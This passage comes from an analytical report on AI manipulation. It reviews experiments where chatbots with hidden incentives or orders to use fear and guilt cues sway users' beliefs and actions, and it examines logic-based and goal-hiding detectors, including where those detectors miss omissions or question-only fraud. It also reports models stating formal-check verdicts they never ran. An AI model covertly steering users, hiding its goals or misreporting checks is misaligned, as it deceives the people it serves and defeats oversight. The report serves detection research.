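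People who talked to a model with a harmful incentive moved about ten points in the intended direction, while those who talked to one with a prosocial incentive hardly moved or moved slightly the other way. Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. But they also suggest that many participants may already have held the prosocial view, which would have left them little room to move towards it. If so, the difference may be due more to people's starting views than to harmful goals making a model more persuasive.

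Overall, the paper reports an average shift of 5.83 points with a hidden incentive and 1.44 with the neutral assistant. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of individual shifts, about 22 points, gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.20, which is small by convention. However, the four hidden-incentive averages in the table come to about 4.2, not 5.83. Reversing the sign of the two prosocial results produces the higher figure, so it seems to count movement towards the statement even when the model was pushing the other way. A clearer comparison, between only the harmful conditions and the neutral ones, gives a difference of about 8.6 points, or a *d* of roughly 0.4.

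This is closer to the result of Sabour and colleagues than it appears from the headline numbers. A small change in ratings can alter which of four options comes first, so a count of switched decisions can exaggerate a modest change of opinion. The final ratings of the harmful option that the model promoted were between 0.34 and 0.68 standard deviations higher than with the neutral assistant.

Individual shifts also vary widely around the average. In PUPPET, half of the people who faced a hidden incentive moved by no more than two points in the direction the study counted, and individual shifts varied just as widely with the neutral assistant. A 20-point change in one person's rating is therefore weak evidence that the assistant manipulated them. The experiment can show that a version of the assistant influences people on average, but an investigator with a single transcript needs other evidence.

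### When people can sign, donate or invest

Both of those experiments relied on people's reports of their own opinions. Akbulut and colleagues, a team mostly at Google DeepMind, also gave participants a chance to act. They ran nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in all, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

In the policy studies, people considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented supplements. About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The remaining third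 talked to a model that had the same covert goal but explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The researchers measured two kinds of belief change. A belief counted as *strengthened* if a person who was neutral or leaned toward the promoted view moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. It counted as *flipped* if a person who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. Participants could then sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus payment for a donation or a supplement trial, or stake it on their investment strategy.

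| Share of participants, in per cent | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
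| Finance: invested the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report the same results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people flipped and 175 did not after talking to the model instructed to manipulate them, so the odds of flipping were 1.87. After the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference between the model and the cards.

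The model affected beliefs most in finance and less in public policy. In health, it did better than the cards only at flipping beliefs, and only when instructed to manipulate; with just the covert goal, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Effects on action were weaker throughout. Conversations with the model made people more likely to agree to a petition and to invest their bonus, but the differences in donations, supplement trials and requests for an adviser could have been due to chance.

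Part of the variation between topics may come from the cards. The health cards showed reviews by other users, which changed more minds than the financial analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. In finance, talking through the two funds may simply have helped people understand them.

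The cards were also one-sided, which limits what the comparison can establish. The experiment measures how much more a conversation moves people than one-sided reading does, and honest argument may account for some of the difference. Akbulut and colleagues call the result "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which announced the study for Google DeepMind, describes it as research on AI's potential to alter thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways". That description is narrower than what the outcome figures measure.

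The investment result counts people who staked their bonus on their own final strategy. They could include people who had resisted the model's advice and favoured the other fund, so the result measures willingness to act on a decision more than obedience to the model.

Results also differed by country. For every outcome in every domain, at least two countries had clearly different rates. India differed from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the two Western countries differed from each other in only five of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit themselves in principle or with money. However, these tests pool people who read cards with people who talked to the model, so they only show that countries differed in their response to the task as a whole. Those differences could come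 from a general readiness to sign or spend, and the tests don't show whether the model had a greater advantage over the cards in one country than in another.

### Whether tactics and personalization matter

Sabour and colleagues found that adding a list of tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions, and concluded that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But even the version without the list had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o gained little from a ready-made list when it already had instructions to look for weaknesses.

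Gemini 3 Pro provides a better test, because the version with only a covert goal had instructions not to deceive. An LLM judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent from the version with only the covert goal. Even so, none of the four policy outcomes differed reliably between the two. Across all topics, explicit instructions made a difference in three of the 12 comparisons, namely strengthened beliefs in finance and both kinds of belief change in health. So manipulative tactics sometimes help, but counting them is a poor way to predict how many people will change their minds.

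People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources of information such as the media. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The judge was also unreliable on difficult cases, where it matched human labels only 57 per cent of the time.

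PUPPET had no condition that gave the model a hidden incentive without tactics, so it cannot isolate the tactics' effect. But the model had the same list of tactics whether its incentive was harmful or prosocial, and people's beliefs shifted ten points when the incentive was harmful and hardly at all when it was prosocial. Shen and colleagues also ran existing manipulation detectors on the conversations and found almost no relationship between the detectors' labels and the size of people's belief shifts. Language models did moderately well when asked to predict the shift directly.

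Personalization made no clear difference either. When the assistant had a harmful incentive, the average shift was 10.38 points with the participant's profile and 9.70 without it. The gap is wider when each shift is measured relative to the matching neutral assistant (10.9 points with the profile and 6.3 without), but individuals varied so much that this could easily be chance. The experiment tested a questionnaire profile in a single conversation, and an assistant that had talked with someone for months would have much more information about them.

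### Whether people noticed

Most participants did not seem to suspect the assistants. In the purchase scenarios, 33 of the 38 people who talked to the assistant with a hidden goal described it as helpful, compared with 39 of 40 for the neutral one. Only five of the 38 mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 11 of 38 in the group whose assistant also had the list of tactics. The tactics may have made the assistant easier to catch without making it more effective, but the groups are too small to be sure. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives directly, so other participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

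Participants in the Gemini study were similarly trusting on policy topics. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective view. The average was 3.7 for the model with a covert goal and 3.5 for the one instructed to manipulate, although both had argued for one side throughout.

### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments included an assistant that disclosed its goal and then argued for the same outcome. If customers were swayed just as much after hearing that the shop would rather sell them a new machine, the arguments would explain the effect, and hiding the motive would have added nothing. A neutral control cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hiding the motive, because a neutral assistant does neither.

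Omission also remains largely untested. Sabour and colleagues showed participants all four options before the conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues described both funds and both supplements. Their participants always knew that an alternative existed, unlike the woman who never learned about the filter. None of the experiments measured whether an assistant can draw out information people would otherwise keep private. PUPPET included data extraction among its hidden incentives, but it measured agreement with a statement, not what people disclosed.

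In all three studies, the researchers gave the model its goal, so the results apply to cases where a company or an attacker instructs an assistant to steer people. They do not measure how often assistants do so unprompted. The nearest evidence on that comes from simulated conversations in which a second language model played the participant. When Gemini was instructed only to help this simulated participant decide, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative cue. Simulations may exaggerate the problem, because the rate under explicit instructions to manipulate was 64.5 per cent with simulated participants, about twice the rate with real ones.

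The conversations were short, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted or what effect repeated conversations would have. Participants knew they were in a study and may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Payments are harder to fake than ratings, but the bonuses were worth only a few dollars, and the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. Research ethics rule out causing serious harm, so these experiments cannot directly test for the "significant harm" required for the EU's ban to apply.

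The models are also ageing. GPT-4o, used in both smaller studies, dates from 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Newer models may argue more persuasively or refuse more often to pursue a hidden goal, and these experiments cannot show which change has affected users more.

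## Turning a conversation into statements that logic can check

An experiment can show that a version of an assistant sways people on average, but an investigator often has only one conversation to judge. Nieves and colleagues propose rewriting that conversation as logical statements, then checking whether they contradict one another or break a rule the assistant must follow. Their 2026 position paper describes the procedure and works through one symbolic example, but reports no software and no tests on real conversations.

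### The verifier and the three moves

The procedure adds a *verification agent*, a program that gathers the evidence by questioning the language model directly or by observing a conversation between the model and a person. When the agent asks the questions, it controls the topic, so it could ask the retailer's assistant what usually causes a drainage fault. If it only observes, it sees the same answers as the customer, but has nothing about the cause to examine if she never asks about it.

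In both cases the conversation has to consist of *dialogue moves*, or formal steps, of three kinds:

- **Open:** an agent names the topic.
- **Assert:** an agent puts forward an argument ⟨*S*, *c*⟩, where *S* is a set of supporting statements and *c* is the conclusion.
- **Close:** an agent signals that it has nothing to add.

A dialogue is *well-formed* if it begins with an open move, continues with assertions that all relate to the topic, and ends with as many close moves as there are participants. The agent that opened the dialogue must also make the final close move.

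These rules suit an interrogation better than a casual conversation. Once a dialogue is open, nobody can ask a second question, so the customer has to start a new dialogue to ask whether there is anything else to consider. Participants also can't take back a statement.

The format comes from Aler Tubella and colleagues' 2021 work on questioning a film recommender, in which an investigator program questions a suspect program. In their example, the investigator opens the topic of films directed by women and asks how varied the resulting recommendations are. The suspect makes ten assertions, each pairing an input (a user and a film) with a label such as "high variety". The suspect then closes, followed by the investigator.

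Three of the ten assertions don't conflict with any assertion about a similar input, so the investigator can rely on them. The other seven do conflict, and the method finds four ways to keep some of them without a contradiction. The 2021 framework therefore treats inconsistent answers as ordinary data and separates reliable assertions from unreliable ones. The 2026 procedure instead gives one verdict on the whole conversation.

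The suspect's answers also needed no interpretation, because its programmers had written a function that counted the genres in each list of recommendations and produced the label. But a language model answers in prose, which a person or program has to turn into arguments.

### Three sets of statements and one test

Once the arguments exist, a function called *f* turns each assertion ⟨*S*, *c*⟩ into a rule, *S* → *c*, meaning "if *S*, then *c*". Open and close moves add nothing in the worked example. The rules from all the assertions together form the *dialogue theory*, which Nieves and colleagues write as Σ<sub>D</sub>. The verifier combines it with two other sets:

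- Σ<sub>P</sub>, the protocol, contains the rules of the dialogue, such as which moves an agent may make.
- Σ<sub>V</sub>, the verification specification, contains the properties that the assistant's behaviour must have.

The conversation passes if no contradiction follows from the three sets together:

Σ<sub>P</sub> ∪ Σ<sub>D</sub> ∪ Σ<sub>V</sub> ⊬ ⊥

Here ∪ joins the sets, ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊬ means "does not lead to".

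Nieves and colleagues give four possible reasons for a failure. Someone may have broken the protocol, the assistant's assertions may be incompatible with one another, the assistant may have violated a required property, or the property itself may be too strict or otherwise inadequate.

The test as described would have trouble finding a broken protocol, because the dialogue theory contains the content of the assertions but not who made which move. The paper's own example has two participants and only one close move. The definition requires two, but the missing move can't be detected from the resulting dialogue theory. To detect such violations, the verifier would have to add facts such as "the model closed at step 4" that could conflict with the protocol rules.

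### Writing down what the assistant must not do

In that example, the verifier opens a topic and the model makes two assertions: *q* because of *p*, and *r* because of *q*. The dialogue theory is therefore {*p* → *q*, *q* → *r*}. The required property is that *r* does not follow from *p*. The two rules together lead from *p* to *r*, so Nieves and colleagues conclude that verification fails.

The letters can stand for a more openly pushy version of the washing-machine conversation:

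- *p*: the machine no longer drains.
- *q*: the machine is not worth repairing.
- *r*: the customer should buy a new machine.

The assistant now says that a machine that no longer drains is not worth repairing, and that anyone whose machine is not worth repairing should buy a new one. Under the property, the assistant must not treat a drainage fault as a sufficient reason to buy.

Whether the assistant fails depends on how the verifier writes that property. Nieves and colleagues leave the logic unspecified and call it *X*. In classical logic, the standard textbook logic, the English sentence "*r* must not follow from *p*" has two plausible translations, where ¬ means "not".

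| Forbidden link | With the assistant's two rules | With *p* asserted as well |
|---|---|---|
| ¬(*p* → *r*): it is false that *p* implies *r* | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| *p* → ¬*r*: if *p*, then not *r* | No contradiction | Contradiction |

In classical logic, "if *p*, then *r*" is false only when *p* is true and *r* is false, so ¬(*p* → *r*) means that the machine no longer drains and the customer should not buy a new one. Given *p*, the assistant's rules imply *q* and then *r*, which contradicts "not *r*".

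The formula *p* → ¬*r* leaves open whether *p* is true. If the machine drains normally, *p* is false, and all three rules can be true together. The contradiction appears only once somebody asserts *p*, because the assistant's rules then imply *r* and the property implies ¬*r*.

In the washing-machine conversation, the customer, not the assistant, mentions the fault. She does so in a question, which is an open move and adds nothing to the dialogue theory. If the verifier uses *p* → ¬*r* and does not record the fault as a separate assertion, the pushy assistant passes the check.

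The formula ¬(*p* → *r*) avoids this problem and agrees with the paper's verdict, but it can conflict with other properties of the same form. Suppose a second property, ¬(*r* → *s*), forbids the assistant from arguing that anyone who should buy a new machine should also buy an extended warranty (*s*). This property implies that *r* is true, while ¬(*p* → *r*) implies that *r* is false. The two contradict each other, so every conversation fails, whatever the assistant says. The verifier would have to test each forbidden link separately.

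The choice of language can also settle the matter without the investigator noticing. The rule language that Aler Tubella and colleagues used for their film policy can express *p* → ¬*r* but cannot negate a whole rule, so an investigator who reused it would get the weaker check.

### Misleading someone without a contradiction

In the original conversation, the assistant never argued that the machine was beyond repair, and everything it said was true. True statements cannot contradict one another, so the dialogue theory is consistent. The same holds for any speaker who misleads people only by choosing which facts to mention.

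To forbid the omission, a verifier could add the property that if the assistant promotes a purchase, it must have mentioned the cheapest known repair. But the dialogue theory lacks most of what is needed to check this. The check requires the product notes, because the filter never comes up in the conversation. It requires a record of what the assistant said, whereas *f* keeps only statements about technicians, machines and water. It also requires a rule that anything missing from the record counts as unsaid, because in classical logic a statement's absence from the record doesn't imply that the assistant never made it.

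With these additions, the omission does produce a contradiction. This confirms an omission that somebody had already thought to look for. Such a check is useful for a shop with a known list of cheap repairs, but much less useful for an assistant that answers questions about anything.

The test is weaker still when the assistant asks the questions. Brännström and colleagues designed an assistant that hides its purpose in the order of its topics, bringing up grandchildren before loneliness. If it only asks questions, it makes only open moves, so all the statements in the dialogue theory come from the elderly person. A fraudster who only asked questions would pass the test for the same reason.

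The listener is missing in both cases. *Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction*, a poster by Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), presents the same group's separate check for manipulation. That check includes statements about what each party believes and what each believes the other believes. The 2026 test has no such statements, so it cannot represent a change of belief.

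### Contradicting oneself without manipulating anyone

Contradictions also have innocent causes. Suppose the assistant says that the machine has a filter behind the lower panel and later says that this model has no filter. The assistant fails the test whether it was trying to confuse the customer, had hallucinated one of the statements, or was correcting a mistake. Even an explicit correction with an apology fails, because the dialogue theory keeps every assertion and the format has no move for withdrawing one. The assistant would have passed if it had kept repeating the wrong answer.

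None of the four reasons for failure that Nieves and colleagues list is an attempt to mislead, so an investigator who treated every failure as manipulation would accuse assistants that are merely unreliable. The investigator would also miss the retailer's assistant by clearing every assistant that passed. The test is better suited to the narrower job of checking whether an assistant contradicted itself or broke a rule written down in advance.

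### Finding the arguments in ordinary prose

Even for that job, the verifier needs an accurate dialogue theory. The function *f* starts from finished arguments, and Nieves and colleagues leave extracting them from prose as an open problem. Researchers in *argument mining* have studied this problem for years. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) divides it into four tasks: cutting the text into units, labeling each unit as a claim or a premise, finding which units are related, and deciding whether each relation is support or attack.

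The number of possible relations between arguments grows quickly as arguments are added. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) covers European Parliament debates with 107 to 198 arguments each. An argument may support or attack any earlier one, so the longest debate has 19,503 pairs to classify. A chat with a shop assistant is much shorter, but a long conversation about a medical problem could also produce thousands of pairs.

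Judging a pair is difficult in itself. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), which uses student essays, reports that language models without special training often miss details when reading two parts of a text together. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, reports that implicit premises and context are particularly difficult. The washing-machine answer has both problems. It lists three facts but never says "so you should buy a new machine", so the extractor must either supply the conclusion or record three unconnected statements.

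### How accurately models translate sentences into logic

The next step is to translate each extracted statement into a logical formula. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) splits this task into choosing a vocabulary of predicates, such as Drains(*x*) for "*x* drains", and writing the formula with it. The paper gives models the vocabulary and tests only the second part, using GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and two versions of Qwen3. A solver, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, checks whether each model's formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula.

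The models were right on 84 to 94 per cent of 159 exercises from a logic course, and on 72 to 80 per cent of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a collection of short reasoning problems written by experts. Errors in the FOLIO references probably explain some of the shortfall there, since earlier work found errors in about 11 per cent of another part of the collection. The models are small or fairly old, and the researchers did not try to improve their prompts, so current models may well do better.

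A conversation is harder to translate into logic because it does not come with a list of predicates. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025), a model trained for this translation reached 55 per cent accuracy without such a list and 70 per cent with an imperfect one.

In *Quizzing the Translation*, Suo and Emami (2026) report that experts confirmed 29 errors among 434 translations of FOLIO sentences by GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model, or about one in 15. The true number may be higher, because a person checked only 121 translations, including all those that a language model had flagged as wrong. Even at that rate, a ten-sentence answer would have only about an even chance of being translated without a mistake, assuming errors in different sentences are independent.

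When the models chose their own vocabulary, 71 to 78 per cent of the translations used predicate names that differed from the reference. This does little harm in a single sentence, where either Blocked(*x*) or Clogged(*x*) works, but it can hide a contradiction across a conversation. For example, an assistant might say the filter is blocked and later say it is not. If the translator writes Blocked(*filter*) for the first statement and ¬Clogged(*filter*) for the second, the solver detects no contradiction.

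### What happens with longer and less tidy text

Contracts are closer to real conversation than textbook sentences, because their readers fill in much that the text leaves unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each with a claim about the clause. The models translated both into logic, and a solver decided whether the clause implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

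All figures below are percentages of the examples. "Missed" means the solver failed to report a contradiction that human annotators had found, and "false" means it reported one where they had found none. "Unusable" means the model's code still did not work after three repair attempts.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Missed contradictions | False contradictions | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
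| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.3 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 28.7 |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right in 48 per cent of cases, and only Claude and GPT-OSS clearly did better. The totals for Claude and Llama do not match the paper's own breakdown of errors, so those two rows are less certain than the others.

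For every model, the solver missed more contradictions than it falsely reported, even though contradictions were the rarest of the three answers. A test that looks for contradictions would therefore tend to pass conversations it should fail.

Unstated assumptions explain much of this. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing set of examples according to strict logic, which changed 18 labels from "contradiction" to "neutral" and another 71 from "implied" to "neutral". In one example, a clause covers information however it is disclosed. A lawyer would take this to include speech, but a solver needs an extra premise saying that speech is a form of disclosure. Similarly, "your machine will be fine after a ten-minute clean" and "you need a new machine" sound contradictory to a customer, but they are logically consistent unless we add the premise that a machine that will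 be fine does not need replacing.

Someone has to decide which premises to add, and people disagree about this. Two annotators gave the same label in 81 per cent of cases, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause implied a claim. The models sometimes added premises with no basis in the contract, such as obligations that continue after the contract ends.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to run the solver themselves and report its verdict. This raised accuracy for all five, to 83 per cent for Claude, but the models sometimes reported a verdict that running the code did not produce. This happened at rates from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen. An investigator has to run the solver separately, because a model's report of a formal check does not prove that the check took place.

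### How one wrong sentence changes the verdict

A single translation mistake can reverse the result. In the pushy version of the conversation, suppose the translator writes the assistant's second rule as *r* → *q* instead of *q* → *r*. Then *r* no longer follows from *p*. Even the strict property ¬(*p* → *r*) no longer causes a contradiction, because all the formulas hold if *p* and *q* are true and *r* is false, so the assistant passes.

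A translation error can also cause the verifier to flag an honest assistant. Suppose the assistant says that some machines with a blocked drain need a new pump, and then that the customer's drain is blocked but her pump is fine. If the translator writes "every machine" instead of "some machines", the solver derives that she needs a new pump, and the verifier reports a contradiction that is not in the assistant's statements.

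*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists reversed implications and confused quantifiers ("some" and "every") among the common translation errors. It also lists errors that occur when a model translates several statements together, such as inventing statements, leaving them out and introducing contradictions. Such errors are hard to spot by comparing formulas as text. Suo and Emami describe a translation of "holding companies hold several companies" that means every holding company holds every company. An existing similarity measure scored it 0.94 out of 1.

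Their own method uses a theorem prover to check whether a translation implies what it should and nothing it should not. It scored the correct version above the damaged one in over 99 per cent of test pairs. But it needs a correct reference formula, and nobody has one for a new conversation.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to check translations into logic without a reference formula. A model translates a sentence into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver compares the two formulas, and if they differ, a model tries to identify the faulty step and repair it. On 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the formulas agreed in 45 to 67 per cent of cases before repair and 79 to 95 per cent after.

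One of the researchers then read 25 of Claude's translations without knowing the solver's result. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful to the original rule, and so were eight of the 11 that had failed. In this small sample, agreement between the two formulas was a fairly good sign that the first translation was faithful, while disagreement often came from a fault in the later steps. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that an unfaithful translation can still pass. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first.

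The method also relied on a fixed vocabulary of close to 200 predicates for each area of law. The researchers drafted each vocabulary by hand, expanded it with a language model and then corrected it. The retailer could build a similar vocabulary for washing machines, but a general assistant would need one that covers any subject its users ask about.

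## Detecting a speaker who hides what it wants to know

The 2026 consistency test cannot detect a fraudster who only asks questions, because the fraudster makes no statements that could contradict one another. But the order of the questions may reveal what the fraudster wants. The goal-hiding framework of Brännström and colleagues describes such an order formally. In a *goal-hiding dialogue*, the seeker postpones its real topic until the respondent seems willing to discuss it. The framework is a planning method for the seeker, so an investigator has to reconstruct the plan from the transcript.

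### Arguments with numbers attached

The framework uses a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, or QBAF, which is a graph of arguments. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support one another as well as attack one another. A QBAF has four parts, written ⟨*X*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, *τ*⟩:

- *X* is a finite set of arguments.
- *R*⁻ lists the attacks, as pairs in which the first argument attacks the second.
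- *R*⁺ lists the supports in the same way.
- *τ* gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its weight before anyone considers the other arguments.

A *strength function*, *δ*, then gives each argument a final score from 0 to 1 that accounts for its attackers and supporters. There are many such functions. Brännström and colleagues use one based on game theory, but their 2023 abstract does not give the formula, so the following calculations use DF-QuAD, a standard formula that Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016.

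DF-QuAD first combines an argument's supporters into a single number, *S*. If two supporters have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, then *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂), and each further supporter adds another factor. It combines the attackers into a number *A* in the same way. An argument without supporters has *S* = 0, and one without attackers has *A* = 0. The strength is then:

- *τ* + (1 − *τ*)(*S* − *A*) if the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers
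- *τ* − *τ*(*A* − *S*) if the attackers are stronger

The argument that the woman should have her washing machine repaired has a base score of 0.5. It is supported by the argument that the filter is probably blocked and cleaning it costs nothing (0.9), and attacked by the arguments that a technician costs 180 euros (0.5) and that the machine is already six years old (0.4). Nothing attacks or supports these three arguments, so they keep their base scores. The attackers combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The supporter's 0.9 exceeds this by 0.2, so the argument for repair has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

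Without the filter, only the attackers remain, and the strength drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15. The graph therefore measures the effect of the retailer's omission, which the consistency test could not do. But the investigator again has to know about the filter already.

### Topics instead of arguments

Brännström and colleagues replace arguments with topics. A topic's strength is its *willingness score*, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how ready the respondent is to talk about it. One topic supports another if discussing the first makes the respondent more ready to discuss the second, and attacks it if discussing the first makes the respondent less ready.

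The seeker can open or close a topic, and the respondent replies by asserting beliefs. This format lets the seeker work through several topics in one dialogue, whereas the 2026 format allows only one. The conversation ends when the respondent asserts beliefs about the goal topic, or when the seeker gives up because willingness for that topic is below a set threshold.

The seeker may not know at first how the topics are connected, and learns this from the respondent's answers. Every belief has a *dependency*, a number from −1 to 1, on at least one topic. A belief that depends on two topics creates a link between them. For example, if an elderly woman says that the house goes quiet on Mondays once her grandchildren have gone home, her answer links the grandchildren to her weekdays at home. If a belief has a positive dependency on both topics, it plausibly creates a support, and if the dependencies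 have opposite signs, it plausibly creates an attack. The 2023 abstract does not state this rule, or which of the two topics supports the other.

Brännström and colleagues prefer this method to a trained model partly because training requires a lot of conversation data, which researchers typically lack for sensitive subjects. But the seeker starts with base scores and dependencies from "prior knowledge", so a nurse, a programmer or another piece of software has to estimate how willing this person is to discuss each topic and what each possible answer implies about the others.

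Two rules then restrict the seeker:

- **Strength monotonicity:** the willingness score of the goal topic must not fall from one step to the next. If *w*ᵢ is the score after step *i*, then *w*ᵢ ≥ *w*ᵢ₋₁.
- **Sensitivity interval:** the seeker may open a topic only when its score lies between a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is there to respect the person's willingness, and the upper bound is there to limit "excessive promotion" of a topic.

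The poster *GOAL-hiding Information-seeking dialogues* sets the bounds at 0.5 and 0.7.

### From grandchildren to loneliness

In the loneliness example, the goal topic starts below the lower bound, and the opening topic, grandchildren, starts between the bounds. Brännström and colleagues give no scores for either topic. The version below uses the poster's bounds, made-up scores and one intermediate topic, the woman's weekdays at home.

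| Willingness score | Grandchildren | Weekdays at home | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After her answer about the grandchildren | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| After her answer about her weekdays | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

At the start, only the grandchildren topic has a score between 0.5 and 0.7, so the assistant asks about it. The woman says the house goes quiet on Mondays. This creates a support from grandchildren to weekdays, and the score of weekdays rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.64. Loneliness stays at 0.10, which the first rule allows because the score hasn't fallen.

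The assistant closes the first topic and asks about her weekdays. She says the days are long and she often has nobody to talk to. Weekdays now support loneliness, which rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.64 = 0.676. This value is between the bounds, and the assistant asks whether she feels lonely.

If she had said that she enjoys having the house to herself, weekdays might have attacked loneliness instead, lowering its score to 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.036. The first rule would then have failed, although the assistant had no way of knowing what she would say. In the poster's more cautious version of the rule, the seeker checks when choosing a topic that willingness for the goal is *estimated* not to decrease. A proof that the assistant follows this version covers only its predictions, so the woman's actual willingness may still fall.

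The upper bound causes a stranger problem, because it can stop the assistant from asking about loneliness just when the woman seems readiest to talk. Suppose she adds that she misses the grandchildren badly, so that both earlier topics now support loneliness. Together they contribute 1 − 0.45 × 0.36 = 0.838, and the score for loneliness rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.838, or about 0.85. On the poster's wording, the assistant may not ask about loneliness while the score is above 0.7, and the first rule prevents the score from ever falling. Brännström and colleagues presumably did not intend this, and a designer could avoid it by letting the upper bound stop further promotion of a topic without blocking the question.

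The model's score of 0.68 is not a measured chance that the woman will answer, or that she will be glad someone asked. The 2023 abstract and the poster illustrate the method without testing it on patients. Researchers could test the scores by stopping conversations at different points, asking people how willing they are to discuss each topic, and comparing their answers with the model's scores.

### Reading the sequence backwards

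To detect a hidden goal, an investigator would look for the sequence that the framework tells a seeker to produce. For a suspected goal *g*, the framework predicts this pattern:

1. At the start, the respondent's willingness to discuss *g* is below the lower bound.
2. The seeker opens other topics first, each when its own score is between the bounds.
3. Willingness for *g* does not fall along the way, and eventually crosses the lower bound.
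4. The seeker then opens *g*.

In the example, the scores for loneliness are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.68, and then the seeker asks its question. A seeker with no hidden goal would wander more. Some of its topics would make loneliness harder to raise, and it might change the subject just as the woman became ready to discuss loneliness.

How well this works depends on when the investigator looks. Once the seeker has asked its question, only the topics it opened are candidates for *g*. Before that, any sensitive topic could be the goal, so the investigator has to test them all. Suppose, for illustration, that a topic's score is equally likely to rise, stay the same or fall at each step. The chance that a given score never falls in ten steps is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent. With 20 candidate topics that move independently, the chance that at least one never falls is about 30 per cent. Real topics are connected,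 so the true figure would differ, but a detector that tries to warn people early will have to cope with many such coincidences. Waiting for the question avoids most of them, but the warning may come too late, because the victim can give away a password in the next message.

Another difficulty is that a transcript contains topics and answers but no willingness scores. The investigator has to estimate them, and may estimate them differently from the seeker. If the investigator believes that the woman was happy to discuss loneliness from the beginning and gives the topic a base score of 0.55, the first condition fails and the same conversation no longer counts as goal-hiding. But concealment depends on what the seeker believed about her, which is even harder to determine.

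A seeker also doesn't always have to open the goal topic. *AIDG* (Adversarial Information Deduction Game, 2026) is a test in which one agent holds private information and another tries to infer it over many turns. A fraudster could likewise work out where someone lives from answers about their commute, nearest park and children's school. The fraudster never asks for the address, so an investigator who waits for the fourth condition would never raise an alarm.

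A simpler check would be to look for abrupt changes of subject. Nieves and colleagues mention "preventing unsupported topic shifts" as a property a verifier could test. This would catch a caller who jumps from the weather to bank details, but it would miss a seeker who follows the goal-hiding framework and uses the previous topics to prepare each new one.

### The same sequence from a fraudster

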